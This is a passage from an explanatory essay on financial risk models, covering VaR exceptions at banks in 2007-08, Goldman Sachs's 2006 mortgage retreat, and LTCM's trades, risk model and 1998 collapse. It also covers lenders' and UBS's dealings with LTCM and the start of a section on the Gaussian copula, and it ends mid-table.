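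### Exceptions in 2007 and 2008

Backtesting exceptions were the only built-in signal that the VaR number was failing. The Society of Actuaries (2009) published the exception counts that three large banks had disclosed. The expected counts differ because Goldman reported a 95% VaR.

| Bank | Exceptions expected per year | Exceptions in 2007 | Exceptions in 2008 | Losing days in 2007 | Losing days in 2008 |
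|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | 2 to 3 (at 99%) | 8 | 3 | 46 | 97 |
| Goldman Sachs | About 13 (at 95%) | 10 | 13 | 52 | 97 |
| Citigroup | – | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 109 |

JPMorgan had 8 exceptions in 2007, days when its loss exceeded its VaR, which was about three times the expected number. In 2008, a much worse year for the markets, its losing days doubled but its exceptions fell back to the expected level. The most likely reason is that the data used to calculate VaR now included the turbulence of 2007, which raised the VaR, so a loss had to be larger to exceed it. Goldman's exceptions look close to the expected number in both years.

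The Senior Supervisors Group found that each firm's losses exceeded its VaR on between 2 and 16 days in the third quarter of 2007. A 99% model should produce fewer than one such day per quarter. When firms recalculated VaR with recent data, it usually rose by 30 to 80 percent.

The number of VaR exceptions was a poor guide to which firms were in trouble. Firms that held super-senior tranches often kept them on the books at or near face value, so the tranches produced no daily losses until the firm revalued them, and the whole loss might then count as a single exception. Most firms told the supervisors that their exceptions came from the jump in volatility, and many planned to make their models react faster. Faster models would fix future VaR figures, but an exception is also a reason to find out which position lost the money and how much more of it the firm owns.

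### Ten losing days at Goldman Sachs

Goldman Sachs entered December 2006 with a net long position in subprime mortgages, so it would lose money if they fell in value. Its mortgage business then lost money ten days in a row. David Viniar, the chief financial officer, told Nocera that Goldman checked every day whether its profits and losses were consistent with its risk models. The losses were small, he said, but by the tenth day he thought the firm should discuss them.

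About fifteen people, including traders and risk managers, spent three hours going through a thick report of the firm's trading positions, its VaR figures and the results of other models. They also asked how the market "felt", and the traders thought it would get worse. Viniar says in his 2010 *Testimony by David A. Viniar to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations* that the group reached no definite view of where the market was going. It decided to cut the exposure anyway, by selling some positions and hedging others.

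A standard backtest could easily have missed ten small daily losses in a row, because all ten would probably fall within VaR and produce no exceptions. But if gains and losses are equally likely and each day is independent, the chance that ten given days are all losing days is only 1 in 1,024. Someone who reads the daily results will notice such a run, and Viniar says he read them every day.

Goldman's finance chief could notice the mortgage losses only because the firm revalued nearly all its holdings at market prices every day. An equally curious finance chief at a firm that carried its tranches at face value would have seen nothing odd. The Senior Supervisors Group found the same divide among the eleven firms it studied. Those that did better had staff who valued complex securities themselves, and some made a trading desk sell part of a position to find out its market price.

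More generally, the supervisors found that firms with smaller losses used several measures of risk, including some as simple as the face value of a position, and argued about them. Firms with larger losses tended to take a "mechanical" approach and accept what their main risk system produced. This difference affected when firms acted. At some firms, concerns reached senior managers in the summer of 2006, which gave them up to a year to sell or hedge cheaply. Others began discussing these concerns in 2007, and by the second quarter hedging was becoming too expensive.

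Some executives only compared their firm's VaR number with a limit, while others asked why it had moved or why profits didn't match it. Aaron Brown, the former Morgan Stanley risk manager, told Nocera that risk measures were already getting worse in the two years before the crisis, and that firms responded by taking more risk. If he is right, some executives should have deferred to their models more.

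Risk managers also told the supervisors that, in stress tests, the larger the assumed shock, the less plausible senior managers found it. UBS had rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic. In these cases, human judgment made the risks look smaller.

The comparison is only suggestive, because the supervisors already knew which firms had lost money when they assessed the firms' habits, relied heavily on what managers told them, and ended their review at the close of 2007. They describe one successful firm that used VaR to look for anomalies in its profits and losses, but don't name it. If that firm was Goldman, their description doesn't independently support Viniar's story.

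### How far to trust Goldman's account

The meeting itself is well documented. A memorandum in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010) dates it to December 14, 2006, and an internal summary of the meeting includes the line "let's be aggressive distributing things". Truthout's *Goldman Didn't Tell SEC About Mortgage Moves for Months* reports that Dan Sparks, the head of the mortgage business, wrote to his team the next day telling them to cut the inventory of risky loans and get out of losing bets on house prices.

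Viniar's account of what came next is harder to accept. He told the Senate that Goldman wanted to get "closer to home", meaning to reduce risk, and that its success had nothing to do with betting for or against anything. But an internal e-mail about a board presentation in March 2007 describes a swing in one class of subprime risk from $6 billion long to $10 billion short in one quarter. The subcommittee put the year's largest net short position at $13.9 billion. One trader wrote in his self-evaluation that he had wanted to get "VERY short". The Los Angeles Times' *Goldman Sachs e-mails suggest firm profited from mortgage mess, Senate panel says* quotes an e-mail in which Viniar himself remarked on what might be happening to "people who don't have the big short".

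VaR only loosely restrained that bet. In August 2007 the mortgage department accounted for about 53 percent of the firm's VaR, and senior managers repeatedly let the department exceed its VaR limit. The e-mails also show managers ordering traders to buy back short positions, and in August one manager hoped this would lower the mortgage VaR. So Viniar's claim that the firm kept trying to reduce its risk is partly true. The subcommittee chose its excerpts to support a case about conflicts of interest.

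The two sides' figures conflict less than they seem to. Viniar put Goldman's 2007 net revenue from residential mortgages at under $500 million, while the subcommittee wrote of billions in gross revenue from the short positions, which leaves out the losses on mortgages that Goldman still owned. Lloyd Blankfein, the chief executive, said in November 2007, "We lost money, then made more than we lost because of shorts."

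Goldman's story is therefore good evidence that a finance chief noticed a pattern, called people together and cut a position, but weaker evidence that VaR helped him. Nocera lists VaR among the indicators of trouble, but Viniar's testimony credits the daily profit-and-loss figures and never mentions VaR. Viniar also concedes that in 2008, with the same daily reports, the mortgage portfolio tended to be long again and lost money.

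## Why did LTCM's own partners trust their models?

LTCM's partners and traders had built many of the fund's models themselves, so the partners didn't have to accept a quant's risk figures on trust. Two of the partners, Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics for their work on pricing options. Even so, in August 1998 the fund lost about ten times the typical monthly move implied by its risk model.

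### A convergence trade, step by step

The US Treasury regularly issues new thirty-year bonds. The newest one is the easiest to buy and sell, so investors pay slightly more for it than for one issued a little earlier. A higher price means a lower yield, the yearly return from holding a bond until it is repaid. *Arbitrage*, a chapter in the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's 2006 book on financial models, reports that the gap between the two yields was seldom much more than a tenth of a percentage point in the 1990s. The gap should shrink over time, because the newest bond loses its trading advantage when the Treasury issues another.

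LTCM's founder, John Meriwether, and his team had made this kind of trade since their days at Salomon Brothers. With $1 billion of each bond and a gap of 0.05 percentage points, it would work roughly like this:

1. The fund buys $1 billion of the older bond. It borrows $980 million of the price, with the bond as collateral, and pays the other $20 million itself.
2. It borrows $1 billion of the newest bond from an owner and sells it, promising to return the same bond later. This is short selling.
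3. If yields on all long bonds rise from 6 to 7 percent, each bond loses about $125 million in value. The fund loses that much on the bond it owns, but it can buy back the other for $125 million less than it received.
4. When the gap closes, the older bond has gained about $7 million relative to the newer one. The fund ends both positions and keeps the $7 million, less its borrowing costs.

The profit is only 0.7 percent of the $1 billion position but 35 percent of the $20 million the fund put in. If the gap doubles before it closes, the fund loses $7 million on paper and must find that much cash for its lenders, even if the trade would eventually make money.

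The returns on LTCM's actual trades were similar. MacKenzie describes a $5 billion position on the gap between government bond yields and the fixed rate on interest-rate swaps, which are contracts to exchange fixed interest payments for variable ones. LTCM committed $100 million to $125 million of capital to it and made $35 million in eight months or less. The profit was again 0.7 percent of the position, but 28 to 35 percent of the capital.

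Finding such trades did not always take advanced mathematics. Meriwether wanted to know why a gap existed before he bet on it. The cause might be a tax rule or a regulation that made insurers hold bonds of a certain maturity. He also had to judge whether the fund could keep borrowing the bond it had sold. He told MacKenzie that mathematics was helpful, but this kind of experience was "more important".

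### What leverage did to the fund's capital

Suppose a fund has $5 billion of capital and $125 billion of assets, so its leverage is 25-to-1. If the assets fall 1 percent in value, the fund loses $1.25 billion, a quarter of its capital. It now has $3.75 billion of capital and $123.75 billion of assets, so its leverage has risen to 33-to-1 although it has bought nothing. A second 1 percent fall would raise the ratio to 49-to-1. To get back to 25-to-1 after the first fall, the fund would have to sell $30 billion of assets, and selling that much could push prices down further.

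In 1998, about 80 percent of LTCM's balance-sheet positions were in government bonds of the seven largest industrial democracies, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets. Its derivatives, by notional value, included more than $750 billion of swaps, $500 billion of exchange-traded futures and $150 billion of options and other contracts. Hedging protected the fund against an ordinary fall in bond prices, but it could still lose money if the securities it owned fell relative to the ones it had sold short.

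Leverage had made LTCM's investors and partners rich. Before fees, the fund returned 59 percent in 1995 and 61.5 percent in 1996. Fees were roughly 30 percent of those gains.

High leverage was also normal on Wall Street. GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the investigative arm of Congress, put LTCM's leverage ratio at 28-to-1, compared with 34-to-1 at Goldman Sachs, 30-to-1 at Merrill Lynch and 22-to-1 at Morgan Stanley. But the SEC told GAO that the securities firms' assets were less volatile, and they tended to have more varied sources of income and funding.

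### The risk model and its safety margins

LTCM told its investors to expect annual volatility (the standard deviation of returns) of about 20 percent of the fund's capital. Its risk model estimated 14.5 percent, and Meriwether told MacKenzie that the actual figure had been only 11 percent.

The partners entered more cautious figures in their model than they had found in their historical data. The gap between the dollar swap rate and the Treasury yield had a historical standard deviation of about 0.12 percentage points a year, but the partners entered 0.15. Correlations between the fund's positions had been 0.1 or lower over five years of data, but they used about 0.3.

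The risk of a fund with many positions depends heavily on how correlated they are. LTCM had thirteen major positions in August 1998. If each had a standard deviation of $10 million, the portfolio's would be $10 million × √(13 + 13 × 12 × ρ), where ρ is the correlation between any two positions.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the portfolio |
|---|---|
| 0 | $36m |
| 0.1 (upper end of what LTCM had observed) | $53m |
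| 0.3 (what its model assumed) | $77m |
| 0.7 (what one partner reported for the crisis) | $111m |

The low volatility helps explain why the partners returned $2.7 billion to investors at the end of 1997, cutting the fund's capital by 36 percent. If volatility had been 11 percent until then, the same positions would have produced volatility of about 17 percent on the smaller capital, still below the 20 percent that LTCM had told investors to expect. But if LTCM had kept the money and lost the same dollar amount the next year, it would have ended August 1998 with $5 billion of capital and leverage of about 25-to-1 instead of 54-to-1.

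The partners knew that such a statistical model leaves out catastrophes. One of them, David Mullins, had helped run the presidential inquiry into the 1987 stock-market crash. So LTCM also ran stress tests for a huge stock-market crash, an Italian default, a Chinese devaluation and the failure of Europe's monetary union. It set aside cash in case lenders suddenly demanded more collateral and bought what amounted to insurance against an Italian default.

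### August and September 1998

LTCM began August with $4.1 billion of capital. Annual volatility of 14.5 percent is about 4.2 percent a month, so the model implied a typical monthly gain or loss of about $170 million. The fund lost $1.8 billion that month, more than ten times as much. It lost $550 million on 21 August alone, as swap spreads widened sharply in the United States and Britain and a telecommunications merger it had bet on fell through.

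Even assuming the 20 percent volatility that LTCM had announced to investors, the August loss was more than seven standard deviations. If returns followed a bell curve, a loss that large would not be expected even once in the lifetime of the universe. A McGraw Hill textbook case puts the fund's total decline to mid-September at about ten standard deviations. Such figures are stronger evidence of a faulty model than of bad luck.

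The partner Richard Leahy told MacKenzie that correlations between the fund's positions jumped to around 0.7. MacKenzie treats this jump as crucial, but the table shows it cannot be the whole explanation. Moving from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the portfolio's standard deviation by only 43 percent, which would turn a typical monthly move of 4.2 percent into one of 6 percent. The individual price gaps must also have moved much further than the model allowed. The British swap spread, for example, averaged 52 basis points in June and July and 92 in September.

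LTCM survived the August loss with about $4 billion of working capital, including a barely used credit line of $900 million, and needed only $2.1 billion to hold its positions. But on 2 September Meriwether told investors about the loss in a fax that was on the internet within minutes. Other firms then expected LTCM to sell, so they would buy what they thought it owned only at very low prices.

The fund's counterparties also had a reason to assign low values to its positions, because each wanted as much collateral as possible before a default. The worst damage came from options on stock indices. Buyers pay more for an option when they expect larger swings in the index, and in 1997 prices implied swings of 20 percent a year or more, although the American index had been moving by 10 to 13 percent. LTCM thought five-year options were too expensive, so it sold them. In September 1998 dealers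 raised the prices further, partly because they expected LTCM to fail. Eric Rosenfeld, a partner, said that unfavorable valuations of these options cost the fund about $1 billion, nearly half the month's losses. By late September, the fund had lost almost 90 percent of the capital it had in January.

### Jorion's explanation: short histories and one matrix

In *Risk Management Lessons from Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), the finance professor Philippe Jorion reconstructed LTCM's risk from public information. He concluded that LTCM had severely underestimated it because the fund relied on recent history and concentrated its risks.

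He also criticized LTCM's use of its covariance matrix, the table of how much each position varies and how closely each pair moves together. In his account, the fund used the same matrix to choose its positions and to measure their risk. Suppose a fund has a hundred possible trades, each with a true standard deviation of $10 million, and estimates from past data are typically 20 percent too high or too low. If the fund picks the ten trades with the lowest estimates, those estimates will average about $6.5 million, because it has mostly picked trades whose risk the data understated. If it then measures its portfolio's risk with the same data, it will repeat the error. Adding a 25 percent safety margin, like the one LTCM used for the dollar swap spread, raises the figure to only about $8.1 million.

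Jorion argues that this method also steers a fund toward trades, such as selling options, that look safely profitable in recent data but are bets against extreme events. LTCM's sales of index options fit this description well.

The Working Group and GAO give some support to the charge that LTCM's bets were concentrated. LTCM invested around the world, but in many markets it was betting that price gaps would narrow. The Working Group also criticizes models fitted to calmer periods.

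Jorion's argument is weakest in how much weight it gives to the matrix. MacKenzie's interviews suggest that the partners used models as a guide and chose trades largely by judgment. A trader who prefers whatever looked safe over the past five years will still produce the bias, even if no computer picks the trades. But the error in my example is far too small to account for a loss of ten standard deviations. The lack of a comparable crisis in the data probably mattered more.

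### MacKenzie's explanation: imitation

MacKenzie argues that other firms had made the same trades as LTCM. Some copied trades they had inferred from dealing with the fund, and others found the same opportunities on their own. Costas Kaplanis, who ran arbitrage trading at Salomon in 1998, called these "consensus trades". Together these firms held much of the same portfolio as LTCM, so when one sold, the others lost money and some had to sell too.

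The selling began before Russia defaulted. Salomon's American arbitrage desk was down about $200 million by June, and its parent company announced on 7 July that it would close the desk. The parent had another desk sell the positions, and that desk sold quickly because it was not accountable for the resulting losses. After the default, firms that had lost money in Russia sold other holdings to raise cash. A large British bank abandoned its bet on sterling swap spreads because its managers disliked the losses. LTCM had assumed that other traders would step in to profit if a gap widened, but in August those traders were selling.

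MacKenzie tests this account against the usual one, a "flight to quality" in which investors everywhere rushed into safer assets. If that was all that happened, similar assets should have moved by similar amounts whether or not LTCM held them. Swap spreads offer a good comparison:

| Country | LTCM's position | Rise in the swap spread, June–July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Would lose if the spread rose | 40 basis points |
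| United States | Would lose if the spread rose | 23 basis points |
| Japan | Roughly neutral | 7 basis points |
| France | Would gain if the spread rose | 6 basis points |

The spreads rose most where LTCM stood to lose from a rise. Similarly, the volatility implied by index option prices rose by 7 to 10 percentage points in the five markets where LTCM had sold options, but by less than 5 in Japan, where it had not. Price data were available for nine of the thirteen major positions. The price movements in all nine were consistent with MacKenzie's account, and five were inconsistent with a flight to quality alone.

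This is good evidence that something besides a general panic hit LTCM's positions, but it doesn't show that imitators were the cause. LTCM's own size and its counterparties' harsh valuations in September would have produced the same pattern, as MacKenzie acknowledges. The price data also came from JWM Partners, the fund that Meriwether's team started afterwards, and former partners have an obvious interest in an explanation that largely blames other people's selling.

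In *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems* (2002), Jorion later cited a study of six American commercial banks whose daily trading results had an average correlation of only 0.12 between January 1998 and March 2000. The figure should have been much higher if the banks had held nearly identical positions. This counts against the theory that new capital rules based on value-at-risk forced banks to sell together, which was Jorion's main target. It is weaker evidence against imitation of LTCM, because many of the imitators were hedge funds and investment banks, and an average over 27 months could hide a few weeks of selling.

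The two explanations are complementary. Jorion's helps explain why the partners thought so little capital was enough, while MacKenzie's helps explain why unrelated trades lost money together and why the British swap spread rose so much more than the French one. Imitation may even have made the trades look safer in the data, since more traders betting on the same gap would at first close it faster.

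### Confidence in their own model

The partners knew where the numbers came from and had raised some of them by hand, so they were not simply deferring to a formula they could not question. Rosenfeld recalled that at Salomon he had used much simpler models than in his academic work, because the extra detail made no difference to the trades. This testimony comes from interviews given after the collapse, but the safety margins and stress tests support it.

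But in all these checks, the partners apparently did not ask what would happen if everyone with similar trades sold at once. They had asked about an Italian default and a stock market crash. They knew that other arbitrageurs' trading would create some correlation between positions, and thought that assuming a correlation of 0.3 was cautious enough. Meriwether later said that the "nature of the world had changed" and that they had not recognized it.

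Being right about prices may have made it harder for LTCM's partners to see that their model of risk was flawed. The fund bet that Royal Dutch shares, which cost about 8 percent more than equivalent shares in its partner company Shell, would lose that premium. The premium rose above 17 percent in the crisis, then disappeared in 2001, as LTCM had expected. The fund had a sound model of what the shares should be worth but a poor one of how much it could lose while waiting, and the partners could learn little about the second from their success with the first.

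The partners stayed confident after the August loss. In his fax of 2 September, Meriwether described the opportunities as "among the best that LTCM has ever seen" and invited investors to put in more money. Because the partners had their own money in the fund, this confidence seems sincere rather than strategic. But they trusted their own judgment as much as a model, and "deference" in the strict sense describes this poorly because they had checked the model themselves. They later made broadly similar trades at JWM Partners, but with less leverage.

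## Why did banks and investors trust LTCM?

LTCM's partners had examined their own models and chosen their own safety margins. The banks that dealt with the fund saw neither the models nor most of the positions, yet they gave it better terms than they gave smaller hedge funds that disclosed more.

Three official reports in 1999 tried to explain why banks and investors trusted LTCM, and they largely agree. They came from the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, GAO and the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of bank supervisors that published *Banks' Interactions with Highly Leveraged Institutions* (1999). The reports are not independent, since GAO drew on the Working Group's findings and Federal Reserve staff sat on the Basle group. Regulators had also missed the problem themselves, which gave them a reason to dwell on the lenders' mistakes.

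### What a lender normally demands

Before a bank trades with a hedge fund, it normally reviews the fund's record, capital, leverage, managers and risk controls. It limits how much the fund may come to owe it, asks for regular accounts and takes collateral, known as margin. Variation margin covers what the fund owes at today's prices. Initial margin is an extra sum, taken at the start, to cover what the fund might owe by the time the bank can close out the trades.

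Suppose a swap has moved $100 million in a bank's favor and the fund has handed over $100 million of Treasury bonds. The bonds cover only the bank's current exposure. If the fund misses its next payment, and the swap moves another $30 million in the bank's favor before the bank can replace it, the bank loses $30 million. Initial margin of that size would have covered the loss, but it would also have limited the fund's growth, because a fund can't pledge the same dollar to two banks.

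| Protection | Usual terms | What LTCM obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Initial margin on derivatives | Required of funds with lower credit ratings | None from most banks |
| Loans against bonds | Slightly less than the bond is worth | Up to the full value of top-quality bonds |
| Variation margin | Often only the fund has to pay it | Whichever side owes money pays it |
| Right to end all contracts | After a fall of about 20 percent in the fund's value | After a fall of 40 to 50 percent |

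A haircut is the gap between a bond's value and the loan made against it. A haircut of 2 percent lets each dollar of capital support $50 of bonds, and with no haircut there is no upper limit. The financial journalist David Shirreff points out in *Lessons from the Collapse of Hedge Fund, Long-Term Capital Management* that LTCM could in theory have borrowed an unlimited amount.

Under the terms in the last row of the table, banks had to wait for large losses before they could close their contracts. LTCM began 1998 with $4.8 billion, so with a 20 percent trigger they could have done so once its capital fell to about $3.8 billion, early in the August losses. With a 50 percent trigger, they had to wait until it fell to $2.4 billion, when the month was almost over. Some contracts measured the fall over a whole year, which could delay the right to close them by months. An earlier trigger would have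 given the partners a reason to keep more capital in the fund, although it might only have brought the crisis forward, with dozens of banks closing their contracts at once.

### A cautious model that bankers ignored

Most banks modelled the further loss they could suffer if a fund defaulted. Their models estimated the most the fund might owe at any point in the life of a contract, even though a bank that collects collateral daily could expect to close out the contract within weeks. For a ten-year swap, that peak is about six times the possible increase in the amount owed over ten days, if interest rates move randomly. Many banks also added up the peaks of separate contracts, so two opposite swaps that cancelled out counted as two large risks.

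The resulting figures were so high that credit officers and traders stopped taking them seriously. According to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, banks set limits at whatever level would accommodate a hedge fund's existing business and monitored only what the fund owed that day. Before LTCM's collapse, they generally did not stress-test how much large hedge funds might come to owe them.

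In this case, bankers set aside a formula that made the risk look large. They had good reason to think the figure was wrong, but they did not replace it with another. This is close to the opposite of the popular account, in which bankers trusted a formula that made risk look small.

### What each lender could see

Suppose a fund makes the same $200 million bet with each of thirty banks. Each bank sees only a modest, fully collateralized trade, but the fund has a $6 billion position that it can't sell without moving the market. If the fund fails, all thirty banks will try to replace the same trade on the same day.

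LTCM's trading habits made the total size of its positions harder to judge. Shirreff reports that when LTCM wanted to get out of a swap, it often avoided a cash settlement by entering an opposite swap and keeping both. If the second swap was with a different bank, two banks depended on the fund instead of one. Banks that did examine LTCM's derivatives often subtracted opposite positions from each other and so underestimated how much trading there was to unwind.

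LTCM gave banks a balance sheet every quarter and, about once a year, totals for its derivatives. Its accounts for the end of 1997 showed both its leverage and the notional value of its derivatives. A careful reader could have learned that LTCM was enormous and heavily indebted, but not the direction of its bets or how much they had in common. Shirreff's claim that the main counterparties had "no inkling" of LTCM's total off-balance-sheet leverage before September 1998 therefore seems too strong.

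Regulators looked at the same kind of figures as the banks. The Federal Reserve surveyed large banks about hedge funds in late 1997 and early 1998, and the banks expressed no concern because they held good collateral. Examiners did not check the banks' actual practices at the time. Large securities firms gave the SEC lists of their twenty biggest derivatives exposures after subtracting collateral, and their remaining exposure to LTCM was too small to appear. The futures regulator had LTCM's 1997 accounts, among more than a thousand sets it received each year, and found no breach of its rules.

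Days before officials visited LTCM's offices, Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, told Congress that hedge funds were "strongly regulated by those who lend the money". GAO found that other firms in the market had also relied on the big lenders for this oversight. A bank that saw a dozen respected competitors dealing with LTCM could easily suppose that one of them had examined the fund closely.

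### Reputation in place of information

Regulators told GAO that LTCM had benefited from a "halo" effect. Lenders appeared to judge it by its partners' credentials instead of by ordinary credit analysis. The partners included two Nobel laureates, Merton and Scholes, and a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, David Mullins.

LTCM had been trading for more than three years when Merton and Scholes won the Nobel prize in economics in October 1997, so the prize probably mattered less than people often assume. Until then, the fund's standing rested on their academic work, Meriwether's reputation as a bond trader, and its high returns.

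The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision found that banks tended to give better internal credit ratings to hedge funds that were larger, had stronger records and had more reputable managers. These ratings had some influence on the collateral a bank required. Smaller and newer funds tended to provide better information but were more likely to have to post initial margin.

Bankers mostly relied on meetings and telephone calls to judge how well LTCM controlled its risks. Most banks had a checklist, but they did not know in any detail what assumptions went into a fund's VaR or how it ran stress tests. They were also reassured when managers had their own money in a fund. The Working Group found that such investments offered less assurance than banks had expected, because some managers had borrowed the money they invested.

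Several very profitable years suggest that a fund's traders can find mispriced bonds, and long public careers make fraud less likely. But a good reputation does not show a lender how large the fund's positions have become or how many other firms hold the same ones, which were the facts that mattered in 1998.

Banks had their own reasons not to press LTCM for more information. Trading with the fund earned them money, and a bank that asked awkward questions could lose that business to a rival. LTCM was also willing to take on risks that banks wanted to pass on. Some banks hoped to learn the fund's strategies from the trades it made with them, which may help explain how so many firms came to hold similar positions.

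LTCM was secretive even when it badly needed help. Two Merrill Lynch executives visited on 9 September 1998, while the fund was seeking new capital, and by Merrill's account they saw no positions, books or documents. James Leach chaired the hearing that the House Committee on Banking and Financial Services published as *The President's Working Group Study on Hedge Funds* (1999). In May 1999, he complained that the partners were still refusing to give a public account of their trading.

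### UBS and the $800 million option

Lenders at least held collateral. Investors had none, and the largest loser outside the partnership was Union Bank of Switzerland, which merged with Swiss Bank Corporation in June 1998 to form UBS. In three stages, in June, August and October 1997, Union Bank made this deal:

1. It sold LTCM an option to buy shares in LTCM's own fund seven years later for $800 million, which was their value at the time. LTCM paid $300 million for the option.
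2. It bought $800 million of those shares, so that it would have them to deliver.
3. It invested another $266 million directly in the fund for at least three years.

If the fund did well, LTCM would buy the shares for $800 million in 2004. The bank had spent $500 million on them, net of the option premium, so it would earn about 6.9 percent a year, roughly the return on a loan. The structure had tax advantages, but the main attraction was the third step, the right to invest directly in the fund. Shirreff, in *Another fine mess at UBS*, calls this right "much coveted", since investors at the time were clamoring to get in.

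The table shows what the bank stood to gain or lose over the seven years, before interest.

| Value of the fund's shares in 2004 | Option and the shares behind it | Direct investment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | +$300m | +$266m | +$566m |
| Unchanged | +$300m | $0 | +$300m |
| Halved | −$100m | −$133m | −$233m |
| Worthless | −$500m | −$266m | −$766m |

A bank that sells an option on ordinary shares can limit its loss by selling the shares as their price falls. The theory for which Merton and Scholes won their prize assumes that the bank can do this at any moment. Union Bank could not do this with LTCM's shares because nobody made a market in them, the fund reported their value only once a month, and the bank had agreed to turn any shares it sold into a loan to the fund that would run until 2004. The contract promised the bank some compensation if the fund became too volatile,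 but only at the end of the seventh year.

Shirreff writes that the bank's risk managers apparently did not face the possibility of a collapse until a review around April 1998, when they could do little about it. The bank later called the transaction "exceedingly complex". Calculating the $766 million in the bottom row takes only addition and subtraction, although pricing the option may have been complex.

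Union Bank had approved other complicated products without understanding them. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission (Eidgenössische Bankenkommission) investigated the LTCM loss together with an earlier one. Its annual report, *EBK-Jahresbericht 1998*, describes the earlier loss, in which the bank's equity derivatives unit lost 625 million francs in 1997, including 120 million from an error in a pricing model. The regulator found weak controls in that unit and concluded that the business had only partly recognized the risks of its complex products.

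UBS lost 950 million Swiss francs (about $690 million) on LTCM in September 1998 and also put $300 million into the rescue. According to American Banker's *UBS Chairman, 3 Top Execs Quit in Hedge Fund Fallout*, the four executives who left on 2 October were Mathis Cabiallavetta (chairman), Felix Fischer (chief risk officer), Werner Bonadurer (chief operating officer of the investment bank) and Andrew Siciliano (head of the investment bank's interest-rate business). The first three had come from Union Bank, and Siciliano from Swiss Bank Corporation, which had not made the LTCM deal. An internal audit found "shortcomings" in risk management but no gross negligence, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hedge fund collapse claims UBS head biggest victim*.

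Credit Suisse's derivatives arm did a similar deal on a smaller scale, lending $100 million and investing $33 million directly, the same ratio of about three to one. It decided in advance that it was prepared to lose at most $100 million, and it reportedly lost $55 million. Both banks dealt with the same admired partners and the same secretive fund, but Credit Suisse lost less because it had capped the amount at stake.

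### A central bank and bankers' own money

Shirreff lists other losers from press reports, and the most surprising is the Bank of Italy, with $100 million. The central bank had put money into a private fund that traded Italian government bonds. Its investment may well have reassured other investors.

Senior bankers had invested their own money too. James Cayne and Warren Spector of Bear Stearns, which settled LTCM's trades, had each put in $10 million. Donald Marron, the chairman of the brokerage PaineWebber, and Sandy Weill, who became co-chief executive of Citigroup, reportedly lost $10 million each. Merrill Lynch employees had $22 million of deferred pay in the fund. Merrill defended this by saying the fund was one of four investments they could choose.

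Shirreff suggests that such ties may have made it harder for credit officers to ask tough questions. That is plausible, since employees may be reluctant to tell their chairman that his investment looks unsafe. But Bear Stearns became one of LTCM's toughest creditors. In September 1998 it demanded another $500 million of collateral to keep settling the fund's trades, and it then refused to join the rescue. If the personal stakes influenced Bear Stearns at all, they did so while the fund was still doing well.

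### Firms that stayed away

Some firms turned LTCM down. Its officials told GAO that these firms believed the fund would not disclose enough about its investment strategies. GAO does not name the firms, but LTCM had little reason to invent them. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets also found banks that declined to trade with hedge funds when they could not get enough information, and the Basel supervisors found institutions that avoided highly leveraged funds or did little business with them.

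These firms refused because information was missing, just as a bank would normally refuse a loan to a company that would not show its accounts. They did not need a better model than LTCM's, or to predict the Russian default. Their caution must have looked expensive in 1995 and 1996, when competitors were earning fees from the most successful hedge fund in the world.

### Were the terms reasonable?

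There is a serious case that the lenders knew what they were doing. They valued their trades daily and held collateral against them, mostly cash and government bonds, and their collateral systems worked well through the crisis. An SEC official told Congress that, up to the rescue, LTCM appeared to have met every demand for collateral from American securities firms. If it had failed, each of its main counterparties might have lost $300 million to $500 million. The eight American firms in the rescue had between $4.7 billion and $42.7 billion of equity, so even the smallest would have lost about a tenth of its equity. Banks also competed for LTCM's business, and one that insisted on initial margin would probably have lost that business without making LTCM any safer.

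The small final losses are weaker evidence than they look, because the lenders avoided larger losses by paying for the rescue. Their estimates of what a default would have cost them also left out any wider damage to markets. And although collateral protected each bank, the banks' demands for more of it were draining LTCM's cash, which made a default more likely.

A bank may sensibly accept no initial margin if it has estimated the possible loss and charged for it, but the supervisors found little sign that the banks had done so. In many cases the records were too poor to show how a bank had reached its credit decision, and GAO concluded that large firms had failed to enforce their own standards. This looks more like an exception made for impressive people than a calculated risk. The case for the lenders does not apply to Union Bank, which had no collateral and far more at stake than any trading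 profit could justify.

The lenders deferred to LTCM's partners more than to its model, whose results few of them had seen. Seeing the results might not have helped, because the banks' own models were also based on the assumption that bets spread around the world would not all lose money at the same time. The lenders would have learned more from a list of the fund's largest positions.

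## How did the Gaussian copula and credit ratings make mortgage securities look safe?

Buyers of mortgage securities relied on credit ratings much as LTCM's lenders had relied on the partners' reputations, and they usually did not examine the underlying loans. By mid-2007, the United States alone had 37,000 structured securities with the top rating, according to Coval and colleagues.

A CDO's credit rating rested on three estimates: how likely each asset in the pool was to default, how much of its value the owner would then recover, and how strongly defaults would cluster. Rating agencies had long records for the first two, at least for companies. They used the Gaussian copula to estimate the clustering.

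### A one-factor model of default

The probability theorist Oldrich Vasicek built the first of these models between 1987 and 1991. *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2013) traces it to a failed business plan. Vasicek's firm wanted banks to swap some of their own loans for shares in a much larger pool, so he had to estimate the chance that many borrowers would default at once.

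In the simplest version, each borrower's assets have a value

value = √ρ × M + √(1−ρ) × Z

M is the state of the economy, which is the same for everyone, and Z is the borrower's own luck. They are independent, and each has a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The borrower's value then also has a standard normal distribution, and the correlation between any two borrowers' values is ρ. A borrower defaults if its value falls below a threshold set by its default probability. For a probability of 5 percent, the threshold is −1.645, because a standard normal variable falls below that level 5 percent of the time.

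For any given M, only luck separates the borrowers, so in a very large pool the luck averages out. The share that defaults is

N((−1.645 − √ρ × M) ÷ √(1−ρ))

where N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. In a one-in-a-hundred bad economy, M is −2.33. With ρ at 0.3, the top line comes to −0.37. Dividing by 0.84 gives −0.44, and N(−0.44) is 33 percent.

Suppose the 5 percent probability covers ten years, each default costs half the loan, and a senior tranche loses money only after the pool has lost 25 percent. The tranche then loses money only if more than half the loans default, which requires M to fall below −1.645 ÷ √ρ.

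| ρ | Share defaulting in the bad economy | Loss on the pool | Loss on the senior tranche | Chance over ten years of any senior loss |
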